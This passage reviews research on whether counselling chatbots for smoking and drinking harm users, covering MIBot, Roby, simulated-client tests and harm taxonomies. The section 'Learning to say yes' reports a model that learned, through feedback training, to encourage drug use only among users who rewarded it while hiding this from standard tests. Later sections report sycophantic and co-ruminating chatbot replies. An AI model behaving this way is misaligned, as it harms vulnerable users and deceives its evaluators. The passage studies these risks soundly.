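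The rises in the table are in points on the readiness ruler, measured from just before the conversation to a week later. An asterisk marks a rise that is compatible with no change.

| | No reflections | First generator | Better generator | Better generator, longer talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 52 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Rise in confidence | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Rise in importance | 0.3* | 0.4 | 0.3* | 0.7 |
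| Rise in readiness | 0.4* | 0.1* | 0.2* | 0.4 |
| CARE score (out of 50) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 35.3 | 36.2 |
| Less confident a week later | 15% | 12% | 21% | 16% |
| Tried to quit in the week after | 35% | 34% | 25% | 38% |

Most of the rise in confidence occurred even without reflections. The extra 0.3 points in the longest version could easily be due to chance. Quit attempts, defined as going 24 hours without a cigarette, were no more common after the conversation than before it. In the longest version, 40% of smokers had tried to quit in the week before and 38% in the week after.

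The reflections made the chatbot seem more empathic. Smokers rated the longest version nearly 5 points higher on the CARE scale than the version that only said "Thank you", yet confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups. If people moved towards quitting because they felt understood, the longest version should have raised confidence more. But the researchers recruited the groups in different weeks and did not assign smokers to versions at random, so differences between the groups could hide a modest effect.

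The general rise in confidence is also weaker evidence than it looks. Brown and colleagues selected people for giving low ratings, and people who give an unusually low rating one day tend to give a higher one the next time, whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean. In *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the group that had the longest version, adding the 43 more confident smokers whom the first analysis had left out, and the average rise fell from 1.3 points to 0.86. Those figures imply that the 43, who had started at about 7.4, gained no confidence on average and may have lost a little. Regression to the mean would produce this result, but so would a conversation that only helped people who lacked confidence. We can't tell which explanation is right without a comparison group that had no conversation.

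Ratings that rise on their own can hide harm from a chatbot as well as exaggerate its benefit. If the average rating in such a group would rise by one point without the chatbot, the chatbot could lower each person's rating by half a point and the average would still rise.

### The thirteen who moved towards smoking

Brown and colleagues classed smokers as having moved towards smoking if their confidence had fallen after a week and they wrote that the conversation had made them realise they wanted to go on smoking. Thirteen of the 349 (3.7%) met both conditions, and the researchers said the chatbot might have hurt them.

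Two of the 52 people who used the version without reflections (3.8%) moved towards smoking, compared with 11 of the 297 who received generated reflections (3.7%). If poor reflections had pushed many people towards smoking, the second figure should be higher. The similar rates are only mildly reassuring, because there were so few cases. The data are compatible with the reflections causing anything from 9 fewer to 4 more people in every 100 to move towards smoking. An increase of 4 in every 100 would be a serious problem, and this study could easily have missed it.

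Among the three versions with reflections, the numbers rose from one to four to six as the chatbot improved, although one might have expected them to fall. In the longest conversation, the chatbot asked people what else they liked about smoking and reflected their answers, which, according to self-perception theory, could persuade someone to keep smoking. But a gap at least as large as the one between 1 of 98 and 6 of 100 would occur by chance about one time in eight, and the same version also had the largest average rise in importance.

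The paper then describes a manual check of the conversations for harmful replies, but the numbers it gives are almost certainly wrong. It reports no evidence of harmful statements in 297 of 349 conversations (85.1%) and poor reflections in the other 52 (14.9%). But exactly 297 smokers received reflections, and the other 52 talked to a chatbot that only said "Thank you" and so could not have produced a poor reflection.

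Just after mentioning the 13 people who moved towards smoking, the researchers write that they reviewed "each of these conversations". Eleven of 13 is 85% and two of 13 is 15%. A plausible explanation is that they found poor reflections in two of those 13 conversations and reported the wrong counts next to roughly the right percentages.

Even if the counts were right, 14.9% would be the share of conversations that contained a poor reflection, not the share of people harmed, and most people who read one may have been unaffected. The figure also looks too low. Strict raters had rejected 45% of the better generator's output, and the filter the team added classified reflections correctly only about 70% of the time. If the filter was equally accurate on good and bad reflections, about a quarter of those that got through would still have been poor, and around three in four conversations with five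 reflections would have contained at least one poor one.

In one example from the paper, a smoker said that going cold turkey was the best way for them to quit, and MIBot answered, "A smoker can't really do that." Brown and colleagues call this reply "quite inappropriate". It discourages someone who has just come up with a plan, and it is false, since people do quit this way. In theory, such discouragement should have lowered the smoker's confidence. But about one smoker in six lost confidence whatever they were told, so even a drop in this person's rating would be weak evidence that the reply caused it.

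People who reacted worst may also be missing from the data. About 14% of those who started the version without reflections withdrew, compared with 18.5% for the longest version, though the difference could be only because the longest version took more time. The researchers also excluded people who seemed insincere, giving toxic language as an example. This is a sensible way to remove pranksters, but it might also have excluded smokers who swore at the chatbot for misreading them.

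### Confronting smokers on purpose

A better test is to randomly assign smokers to a chatbot that behaves well or one that behaves badly. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) did this with 229 smokers in the Netherlands. Each had two short sessions with a chatbot called Roby, which used motivational interviewing (MI) with about half of them. With the rest it was confrontational, expressing concern about how much they smoked, challenging excuses such as only smoking socially, giving unrequested advice and pressing them for a quit date.

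People wrote all of Roby's replies in advance, and an addiction psychologist reviewed them. The experiment therefore tests confrontation alone, without the misreadings and garbled sentences that a language model might add.

Smokers liked the confrontational version of Roby less than the MI version. After the second session, they rated its empathy 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the MI version, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also reported a weaker working relationship with it and were less satisfied. Their engagement fell between the sessions, while engagement with the MI version held steady.

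Yet their average intention to quit, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.3 to 5.9 with confrontation and from 5.3 to 6.3 with MI. The final difference between the groups, 0.35 points, could easily be due to chance. When He and colleagues looked at the change from the end of the first session to the end of the second, intention rose significantly in both groups but more with MI. Belief in one's ability to resist smoking rose significantly only with MI. These analyses were exploratory, so they deserve less weight than the comparison the researchers had planned.

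Similarly, in the trial where human counsellors gave problem drinkers the same feedback in two styles, confronted clients improved on average, but less than the others. The chatbot experiment also shows that people can dislike a chatbot's manner, find it unempathic and still come away somewhat keener to quit. This fits the idea that people can direct their reactance at the chatbot without losing their wish to quit.

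Confrontation did not make more people quit either. Among eligible participants, 18% of the confrontational group failed to finish, compared with 23% of the MI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the older trials with human counsellors, confrontation had often made people leave. But the participants in the chatbot study were students earning course credit, which gave them a good reason to finish even a conversation they disliked.

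The students were also an easy group to test a chatbot on. On average, they were 21, smoked about five cigarettes a day and scored 1.2 on a dependence scale that runs to 10. Many were already thinking about quitting. Someone who has smoked 20 a day for 30 years and failed to quit six times has heard far more criticism and may be hurt much more by it.

The confrontation was also gentle. The researchers interviewed 16 of the participants, and one woman from the confrontational group said she had been reluctant to start because she expected to hear that she had to quit, but "it wasn't like that". A few others in her group did feel coerced. Several valued the facts the confrontational version gave them, and the interviewees generally found it easy to talk to something they didn't think was judging them. So the experiment shows that a mildly pushy chatbot with accurate information doesn't discourage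 most young, light smokers from quitting, but this may not hold for a chatbot that insults people or tells them they will fail.

An earlier experiment, *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2022), compared an MI version of Roby with a neutral one that replied with fillers such as "Got it, let's move on" or repeated what the smoker had typed. Among 153 smokers, the two versions scored almost the same for empathy, engagement and working relationship, and motivation to quit rose by a similar amount with both. The versions may have been too similar to show a difference, since smokers found even the neutral one fairly MI-like. Still, two sets of results now suggest that much of the effect of these short conversations comes from asking people about their smoking, so dull or slightly inaccurate reflections may not reduce it much.

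In the same experiment, Roby sometimes misunderstood people and gave the wrong answer, yet smokers rated its communication 4.2 out of 5 on average. He et al. call this a mismatch between perception and performance. The average combines ratings from smokers who met an error and smokers who didn't, so it doesn't show how those who met one felt, though they may have forgiven the mistake.

### A chatbot that writes everything

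In November 2024, Ali and colleagues tested a fully generative MIBot, which could go wrong in far more ways. It ran on GPT-4o, and other instances of the model monitored the conversation. The researchers again recruited through Prolific and selected 106 smokers, nearly all with low confidence, from 159 who took part. Conversations lasted about 19 minutes.

Confidence rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.6 just after, and was still 4.5 a week later, a gain of 1.7. Importance rose by 0.5. Readiness rose by 0.3, which could be chance. The gain in confidence was larger than the 1.3 points for the best earlier version, but these smokers started about half a point lower, so they had more room to drift upwards. The study had no control group.

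About 60% of the smokers were more confident a week later, 28% had not changed, roughly 12% had dropped by one or two points, and 2% had dropped by more. Reporting only that one smoker in seven lost confidence after talking to an AI would be misleading, because 15% of smokers in the 2022 study lost confidence after talking to a chatbot that made no reflections. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the similar rates suggest that most of these drops are ordinary week-to-week variation in self-ratings. A smoker may have had a bad week at work or tried to quit and failed. However, the count may miss some people whom the conversation discouraged, because anyone who started at 0 could not go lower.

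MIBot's average CARE score was 42, up from 36 for the longest version of the earlier chatbot, and 11% of smokers gave it a perfect 50. Nurses in an earlier study averaged 46, and 48% got a perfect score. Smokers gave MIBot its lowest marks for making a plan of action with them, possibly because it was instructed not to plan too early. When asked to describe it in three words, six people chose "repetitive" and one chose "overbearing".

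CARE scores from different years are hard to compare, because people's expectations change. In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, Zhu and colleagues ran the longest 2022 version again, unchanged, with a new group of 129 smokers. The new group found the chatbot significantly less empathic than the 2022 group had. Nearly two thirds of the new group had used ChatGPT, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that it had raised their expectations. However, the people who knew ChatGPT best did not give significantly lower CARE scores than the rest, and the new group was also a few years older. The changes in confidence, importance and readiness did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a difference in perceived empathy again came with little difference in these ratings.

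Ali and colleagues used AutoMISC, their automatic MISC coder, to check how well the 2024 conversations followed MI. It codes each statement based on that statement and up to five previous turns. They also ran it on published demonstrations of good and bad counselling, mostly from public websites.

| | Bad demonstrations | Good demonstrations | MIBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent counsellor statements | 48% | 92% | 98% |
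| Reflections per question | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 23% | 53% | 59% |

Two MI clinicians and two engineering students coded ten of the transcripts by hand. AutoMISC agreed moderately well with the clinicians, with a kappa of about 0.6 for counsellor statements and slightly higher for client statements. The human coders agreed with one another about as well, so the program seems accurate enough for calculating averages.

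AutoMISC is much less useful for finding harm. In the ten transcripts, MIBot made 58 statements per conversation. If 2% of them were not MI-consistent, that would be about one per conversation, and AutoMISC is not accurate enough to identify it. Like human MISC coders, AutoMISC also does not assess whether a reflection is accurate. The instructions even class any sympathetic comment that agrees or sides with the client as MI-consistent, so a chatbot that warmly agreed with someone's reasons for smoking could score very well.

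In a conversation that Ali and colleagues published in full, the chatbot MIBot repeatedly treated a smoker's mild practical thought as a passion. The long-time smoker said that they would spend the money saved by quitting on home decor. MIBot replied that picturing how their living space could change might feel exciting, and asked which items they had been dreaming about. "Not really just home decor in general," the smoker answered. MIBot said that this made sense, but continued to talk about creating a fulfilling space. This seems to have done no harm. The smoker later asked which products help people quit, and said that nicotine replacement sounded good.

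Ali and colleagues have released all 106 transcripts, with each smoker's ratings and the AutoMISC codes. Someone could read the conversations without knowing the outcomes, mark every reflection that misreads or discourages the smoker, and then check whether the smokers who received those reflections lost confidence more often. The answer would be rough, because only about 15 people lost confidence. It would still be more direct evidence than any average, though differences between the smokers could explain part of any link.

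### Longer use, and the shortage of studies on alcohol

Most smokers in these studies had either one conversation with a chatbot or two on the same day. Someone who uses a chatbot for months encounters more errors and has more chances to stop using it.

Borsari and colleagues, at the University of California, San Francisco, built a chatbot called TAMI and randomly assigned 39 smokers from primary care clinics to use it and 41 to receive usual care, which was a leaflet and suggestions of local services. The TAMI group was meant to have at least 12 sessions over six months. TAMI classified each message by topic and direction, then picked one of 385 prewritten reflections. The researchers plan to report the trial's outcomes in a later paper, but they have published interviews with nine TAMI users.

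Users mainly complained that TAMI did not understand them or forgot what they had said. One woman asked why she should bother to write if the responses had no bearing on what she had told it. Another liked its questioning tone and said she would have "hung up" if it had given her statistics about how bad smoking is. Neither said TAMI had made her want to smoke. The complaints fit the milder kind of harm, in which people who feel unheard stop using the chatbot. All nine users were women, and people who had given up on TAMI in disgust may not have wanted an interview about it.

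*Chatting your way to quitting* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of Roby, offering five weekly sessions to 102 mostly young, light smokers who wanted to quit within two weeks. Only 58 completed the programme. Nineteen people (18.6% of those who started) reported not smoking at all since their quit date, and 38 (37.3%) reported not smoking in the past week, counting everyone who dropped out as a smoker. The study had no comparison group and did not test anyone's breath or saliva, so the results don't show whether Roby helped. They do show that chatbot studies can measure smoking as well as how people feel about it. The team kept the replies scripted partly because it feared what an uncontrolled language model might say.

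Other teams have started to test generative chatbots with people who smoke. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people access to BeFreeBot alongside a programme of text messages, and surveyed them after four weeks. In *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, Liu, Calle and colleagues (2025) ran a feasibility study of another chatbot. Pilots like these can show whether people will use a chatbot and whether its responses are mostly appropriate. But a study with 23 users would miss a harm that affects one person in 25 about 39% of the time.

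There is less evidence about people who drink. In 2024, Steenstra and colleagues developed a virtual counsellor for alcohol use, powered by a language model, and compared its language, safety and MI skills with those of human counsellors. Ali and colleagues cite this study as showing that a fully generative chatbot can be effective for alcohol use, but good MI skills don't show whether people drink less afterwards. It would be risky to assume that results from young smokers apply to heavy drinkers, some of whom talk to a chatbot while drunk and some of whom could become dangerously ill if they stopped drinking suddenly.

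### How many people it would take

Suppose that 4% of smokers move towards smoking after a chatbot without poor reflections, roughly as in the 2022 study, and that poor reflections raise this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of significance, a trial with two equal groups needs about this many people in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

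Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. With shares of 0.04 and 0.06, a study needs about 1,900 people per group, or 3,800 in all. This number depends heavily on the size of the harm.

| Share moving towards smoking | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 4% rising to 5% | 6,700 |
| 4% rising to 6% | 1,900 |
| 4% rising to 8% | 550 |
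| 4% rising to 10% | 280 |

By the same reasoning, the 2022 study, with 52 smokers in one group and 297 in the other, would have reliably detected a harm only if reflections had raised the share to about 13% or 14%. Its finding of no difference therefore rules out little beyond a very large harm. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial comparing a single MIBot session with a simpler digital programme. Unless the trial is very large, it will be better at measuring average benefit than at detecting a small group whom the chatbot sets back.

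A trial of 3,800 people would be large but feasible. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction* lists a 2019 trial in which Perski and colleagues compared versions of a quit-smoking app with and without a supportive chatbot among 57,214 smokers. According to Zhu and colleagues, the chatbot version increased engagement and success in quitting. At the £6.50 per person that Ali and colleagues paid, payments to 3,800 smokers would total about £25,000, which is little compared with the harm of giving a harmful chatbot to a million people.

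Researchers could also run a smaller trial by randomising the reply itself, so that everyone in one group receives a single clumsy reflection and everyone in the other receives a sound one at the same point in the conversation. In an ordinary trial, if 2% of replies are poor, only about a third of 20-reply conversations contain one, so a poor reply would have to push an extra 6% of its readers towards smoking to raise the overall share by 2 percentage points. If everyone in one group received a poor reply, the same harm would raise that group's share from 4% to 10%, which takes about 280 people per group to detect.

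An ethics committee would reasonably object to telling smokers that they can't quit. It might accept a reflection that misreads them slightly, since the confrontational Roby was already much pushier than that. The researchers could correct the error at the end of the conversation for half of the people who received it, which would also test whether an apology repairs the damage.

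## Tests with simulated clients

Trying an untested chatbot on people in early recovery would be unethical because they could relapse, so researchers can have a second language model play the client instead. Developers can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, such as a drinker mentioning suicide, and test every chatbot with the same clients. However, these tests can only show harms from poor reflections that the programmers anticipated or that the model learned to simulate.

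### Building a simulated smoker

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* describes Evoke-Sim, a simulated smoker for testing counselling chatbots. The researchers began with the 106 conversations between smokers and MIBot that Ali and colleagues had released. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to condense each conversation into a profile of the smoker's background, reasons to change, barriers to change and acceptable next steps. They kept 83 profiles and added each smoker's questionnaire answers, including the readiness ruler. In one profile, a parent who smokes ten cigarettes a day thinks quitting is very important but isn't very confident of managing it. Smoking immediately relieves the parent's stress, but the parent might accept one smoke-free break a day.

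At first, the model playing the smoker sees only the background. A program then releases at most one more item per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about it. The conversation has three stages. In the first, the smoker must mention at least one reason to change and one barrier. In the second, change talk must come to outweigh sustain talk. In the third, the smoker discusses next steps and commits to one.

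GPT-5.2 also labels what each side says. From the second stage on, the program takes the smoker's ten most recent labels and subtracts the number for sustain talk from the number for change talk. If this change score reaches 3, the third stage begins. If it falls to a floor, the smoker ends the conversation. The floor depends on *R*, the sum of the smoker's three ruler ratings:

floor = −3 − *k*, where *k* is (*R* − 4)/5 rounded down and kept between 0 and 3

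A simulated smoker who rates confidence at 2, importance at 8 and readiness at 5 has a total of 15 and leaves at −5. A smoker with a total of 8 or less leaves at −3, so less motivated smokers leave sooner. Smokers also leave if the counsellor keeps pressing for a plan during the first two stages.

If the counsellor confronts or tries to persuade the smoker, the program makes the smoker refuse to open up or reply with a barrier to change. Evoke-Sim therefore can't test whether confrontation causes sustain talk, because its designers built that effect into the program. It can only test how often a chatbot does things that MI experts consider harmful, and whether the chatbot brings out change talk in the order they recommend.

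### Nine in ten gave in to a bully

The researchers tested three chatbot counsellors: MIBot, MI-Evoke (a version of MIBot with extra guidance on strategy), and one instructed to be persuasive and confrontational. Each talked to all 83 Evoke-Sim smokers and to 83 simpler simulated smokers, for which the model playing the smoker was given the whole profile from the start. GPT-5.2 played all the counsellors and smokers. The table gives the share of conversations in which the smoker committed to a next step.

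| Counsellor | Simpler simulated smokers | Evoke-Sim smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational chatbot | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot | 94% | 23% |
| MI-Evoke | 100% | 99% |

The confrontational chatbot confronted or tried to persuade the simpler simulated smokers about 18 times per conversation, and nearly nine in ten still agreed to change. A developer who tested only with clients like these would conclude that confrontation is harmless.

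Evoke-Sim separates the three counsellors much better, but MI-Evoke had an unfair advantage because it received Evoke-Sim's own running information about the state of the conversation. MI-Evoke's 99% is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with people.

MIBot's 23% may be too low, because Evoke-Sim's designers may have overcorrected and made their simulated smokers more stubborn than the real ones. When MIBot talked to the real smokers, 59% of their change and sustain talk was change talk. With the simulated versions, the average change score at the end was −0.9, which means slightly more sustain talk than change talk. The comparison is rough, because the score covers only the last ten labels and MIBot was running on a newer model.

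The simulated smokers also made things up. With MIBot, 47% of the Evoke-Sim smokers' turns and 55% of the simpler smokers' turns contained a fact that wasn't in the part of the profile they could see. The figure for the real smokers was 7%, but it was bound to be low because their profiles came from those same conversations. Invented facts matter when testing reflections because a chatbot can't accurately reflect a client whose story keeps changing.

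### Resistance that gives way too soon

Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, compared simulated clients with human transcripts. They took 86 recorded motivational interviewing (MI) sessions on topics such as drinking and smoking, and had models play the same clients in conversations with a chatbot counsellor. Four MI experts on the research team rated the realism of a small sample.

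| Who played the client | Motivated to change by turn 20 | Average turns until motivated | Realism (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told only the problem | 100% | 6.6 | not rated |
| Model with a full profile | 96% | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Model with a profile and a list of possible actions | 94% | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 69% | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| Human in the recorded session | 48% | 27.6 | 4.7 |

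Telling the model to be difficult did not help. When the researchers asked for clients with the lowest possible openness to the counsellor, the experts still gave those from the third method 5 out of 5 for openness. Clients from Yang and colleagues' own method, which tracks the client's state of mind and chooses actions at the frequencies seen in the recordings, scored 1.3. Simulated smokers probably agree too readily with the chatbot because developers train language models to be agreeable. The same training might make a chatbot agree too readily with a real smoker.

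The human benchmark is imperfect too, because the recordings are demonstration videos with actors, who may resist for as long as the lesson requires. The actors also talked to human counsellors, while the models playing clients talked to a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the counselling.

Another approach is to train a model to play a client who resists. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, trained one on 1,849 Chinese sessions of general counselling. Public datasets contain little resistance, so the researchers had a model add it by rewriting some of the clients' answers, and counsellors checked the labels. The simulated client cooperated in 61% of its replies, compared with 88% for an earlier simulator, and counsellors found it more realistic. *PatientAct* (2026) also reports resistance that scored 0.67 points higher for authenticity than that of earlier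 simulators, on a five-point scale.

Liu and colleagues used their simulated client to test chatbots. It resisted 41% of the time with GPT-5.1 and 44% with Gemini 3 Flash, which they took as a sign that the models often provoke resistance. But it also resisted 38% of the time when they gave it the counsellors' lines from the original dataset. Most of the resistance seems to come from the client's training rather than from anything the chatbots did wrong.

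There is even less evidence that simulated clients relapse as real ones do. *ChatThero* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) based simulated patients on posts in online recovery communities and then added stressful events to their lives. Setbacks resembling relapse became more common, which the researchers describe as matching real-world patterns. This is a weak test, because a model trained on text about addiction will have learned to associate stress with relapse. A better test would check whether the simulated patients relapse about as often as real ones, and after similar events.

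### Deciding what counts as harm

Steenstra and Bickmore (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, drew up a list of harms that researchers can use to count them. They based it on earlier research and interviews with ten psychology professionals and a malpractice lawyer. The interviewees pointed out that therapy often has to be uncomfortable, so a client who feels worse hasn't necessarily been harmed. They compared feeling misunderstood or judged to a bruise, and more serious consequences, such as dropping out early or getting worse, to a cut. Most poor reflections would presumably cause the milder kind of harm.

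The taxonomy separates immediate risks, such as a suicide plan or a threat to someone else, from potential risks that build up more slowly. The potential risks are worsening symptoms, feeling overwhelmed, damage to the relationship with the chatbot, and losing interest or leaving. An evaluator rates signs of these, such as hopelessness, on scales from 1 to 10 and compares the ratings with the client's starting point. Steenstra and Bickmore suggest that a change of more than one point could be a warning, but they had no data to set a threshold.

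For people with addictions, they propose also tracking craving, the amount used, intoxication or withdrawal, dishonesty about use, and ambivalence about changing. Ambivalence is an awkward choice for motivational interviewing because a counsellor would see an increase as progress in a drinker who saw no problem last week and is unsure today about changing.

### Fifteen simulated drinkers and six systems

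Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, turned a revised version of the taxonomy into an automated test. They created 15 simulated clients with alcohol use disorder by combining five types of drinker from a national survey with three levels of readiness to change. Gemini 2.5 Pro played every client. Before each reply, it generated the client's interpretation of the counsellor's message, adjusted ten ratings, such as hopelessness and craving, and selected a way for the client to cope with the resulting emotion.

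After each session, a model wrote a journal of the drinker's next week and recorded any harms under ten categories, including relapse, shame, dropout and suicide. It also rated how far the counsellor was to blame. The researchers planned four weekly sessions for each pairing of a drinker with a system. They ran the more common types of drinker more often, which made 30 pairings per system and 720 planned sessions in total. Only 369 sessions took place, because the simulated drinkers due to attend the rest had dropped out or died.

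One of the six systems was designed to be harmful. It told simulated drinkers that they were selfish and would never change, and all 30 left after one session. The table shows the results for the other five systems.

| System | Harmful events | Suicides | Psychological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5), minimal instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with an MI prompt | 262 | 1 | 2 |
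| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) with the same MI prompt | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| A government booklet about drinking | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The MI prompt was associated with two thirds more harmful events for ChatGPT. Steenstra and colleagues suspect that playing a therapist weakened the model's ordinary safety training. But Gemini did much better with the same prompt, so MI alone can't explain the result. Gemini may also have had an advantage because another Gemini model played the drinkers, and models from the same family may interact unusually smoothly.

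The differences are probably less certain than they appear in the researchers' tests. The researchers modelled harmful events as independent, but one bad week could easily lead a simulated client to relapse, quarrel with someone and miss a shift at work. The differences in suicides were too small to be statistically significant.

### Too many disasters

The total number of harms is hard to believe. Excluding the harmful chatbot, there were 1,598 harmful events in 339 sessions, or nearly five per simulated week. Thirteen of the 150 simulated drinkers (9%) died by suicide within about a month. Suicide is far rarer among real people in treatment for drinking. Moos estimated that 7% to 15% of people are worse off after treatment for a substance problem, whereas few of the simulated drinkers can have escaped harm.

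The result for the booklet is even more suspicious. Simulated drinkers who read it had the most harmful events, and their recovery scores fell. Real drinkers often did well after receiving only a self-help book or a letter. The simulation may have failed because it had the drinkers produce a private thought after each passage. With nobody to answer them, gloomy thoughts could have led to more gloomy thoughts. Because the method found an ordinary booklet more dangerous than any of the chatbots, it is not yet a reliable way to estimate how much harm a chatbot does.

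To validate their simulated drinkers, the researchers had each one fill in clinical questionnaires. The answers closely matched the character descriptions, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. This shows that the model can stay in character, but not that the character behaves like a real person. Nine people who knew about addiction treatment also read 30 first sessions and rated their realism at 3.8 out of 5 on average. They liked the weekly journals best. However, they had no human transcripts to compare the sessions with, and some complained of melodramatic language or of drinkers who were supposed to be ready for change but sounded hopeless.

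Steenstra and colleagues calculated that 30 pairings were enough for stable averages. Adding more simulated drinkers would make the estimates more precise but would not correct any bias in the simulation.

The dropout figures have similar problems. The researchers counted every dropout as a harm, but some real clients leave because they have got the help they wanted. The average attendance isn't implausible. With the five systems that weren't designed to be harmful, the simulated drinkers completed an average of about 2.3 of the four sessions, and real people with milder drinking problems often attend only one or two sessions of MI.

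The Toronto researchers could run a fairer test of whether simulations can predict harm, because they already know which of the smokers behind their 83 profiles became less confident after talking to MIBot. They could check whether the simulated versions of those smokers also respond worst. If the simulated versions don't, simulated clients are not much use for predicting whom a poor reflection will set back.

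### Learning to say yes

Tests with simulated users have also shown how a chatbot could learn to encourage drug use without anyone intending it. Companies often ask users to rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and may be tempted to train models directly on those ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They repeatedly had the chatbot answer simulated users, had another model rate the answers as those users might, and trained the chatbot to make well-rated answers more likely.

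In conversations resembling therapy, some simulated users said they felt tempted to use drugs and gave good ratings to replies that supported giving in. The chatbot almost always behaved well before training, but within a few training cycles it was encouraging these users to give in. In another set of conversations, users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

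Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and to give it only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour gets the highest average rating and makes the problem hard to spot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed almost no change. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in some tasks it led to subtler manipulation.

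This experiment used much weaker models than today's. The researchers also decided in advance that some users would reward encouragement, so the study doesn't show how many real people would. But the incentive exists wherever developers train chatbots on user approval. A smoker who reads "It makes sense to keep the one thing that calms you" may well give it a thumbs up. Developers who trained a counselling chatbot to raise its CARE score could have the same problem.

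### Agreement in newer models

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that excessive agreement, often called sycophancy, was still common across the leading models of the time. In its experiments, even brief conversations with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right in a dispute and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the model more. If smoking works the same way, a chatbot that sides with an ambivalent smoker could strengthen the case for smoking and become more popular by doing so. But the comparison may not apply, because people in a dispute usually want to be right, while an ambivalent smoker already partly agrees with the case for quitting.

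*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found that about 19% of responses passed its check but still scored high for sycophancy. The paper estimates that this would amount to tens of millions of such responses a day, but that assumes ordinary users write messages like those in the audit, which is doubtful. Neither study looked at substance use.

In transcripts of simulated drinkers' psychological crises, Steenstra and colleagues found that the main pattern was co-rumination, in which both sides dwell on the same misery without making progress. One drinker described depression as being trapped in a flooded mine, and Character.AI's chatbot discussed how to feel a way along the walls. In another exchange, the chatbot called the idea of a life trapped inside a torture machine "an excellent metaphor".

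These replies build on the client's own image, as a complex reflection would, so a rater reading them one at a time might accept many of them. One of the nine reviewers said such sessions had "a lot of reflecting when there could have been some redirecting." Another thought the two AIs had become stuck in a loop. A person might have changed the subject or closed the window much sooner, so the transcripts show that the chatbot can write such replies, but not how often it would write them to people.

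Simulated clients are better for testing what a chatbot does than for predicting what happens to clients afterwards. For example, a scripted client could answer an inaccurate reflection with "I never said that", and researchers could count how often the chatbot then drops its interpretation. This test would work even if the client were not realistic in any other way.

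## Reports from chatbots in public use

Few people who want to talk to an AI about their drinking or drug use have access to MIBot or Roby. Most of them probably use ChatGPT or another general assistant, which generates all of its own wording and wasn't designed for addiction counselling. By early 2026, some 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. If only one in a thousand of them asked about alcohol or drugs, that would be 230,000 people a week, more than 2,000 times the 106 smokers who tested the fully generative MIBot.

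The true share could be much higher or lower, because the main surveys ask about moods rather than substance use. In November 2025, Brown University School of Public Health (2025) announced the first nationally representative estimate for young Americans. About one in eight had used a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and use was most common at ages 18 to 21. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in a similar survey, conducted a year after the first, the share among people aged 12 to 21 had risen from 13.1% to 19.2%. People also drink when they are sad or stressed, so some of these conversations must involve alcohol or drugs.

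Most of the young people said they had told nobody that they used chatbots for help. If a chatbot gave one of them bad advice about pills, a parent or doctor would probably not hear of it in time to correct it.

Health Tech World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* reports that researchers suspect many young people use chatbots because they can't get an appointment with a professional, and that others are used to asking AI about everything. Someone without a therapist may have no other help, so comparing a flawed chatbot with a good counsellor could make the chatbot look worse than it is.

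Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. More of them thought chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than thought chatbots help, and many others weren't sure. Younger adults were also largely pessimistic, although a growing number of young people use chatbots. These are opinions about other people's experiences, so they are very weak evidence of harm.

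### Good marks with dangerous exceptions

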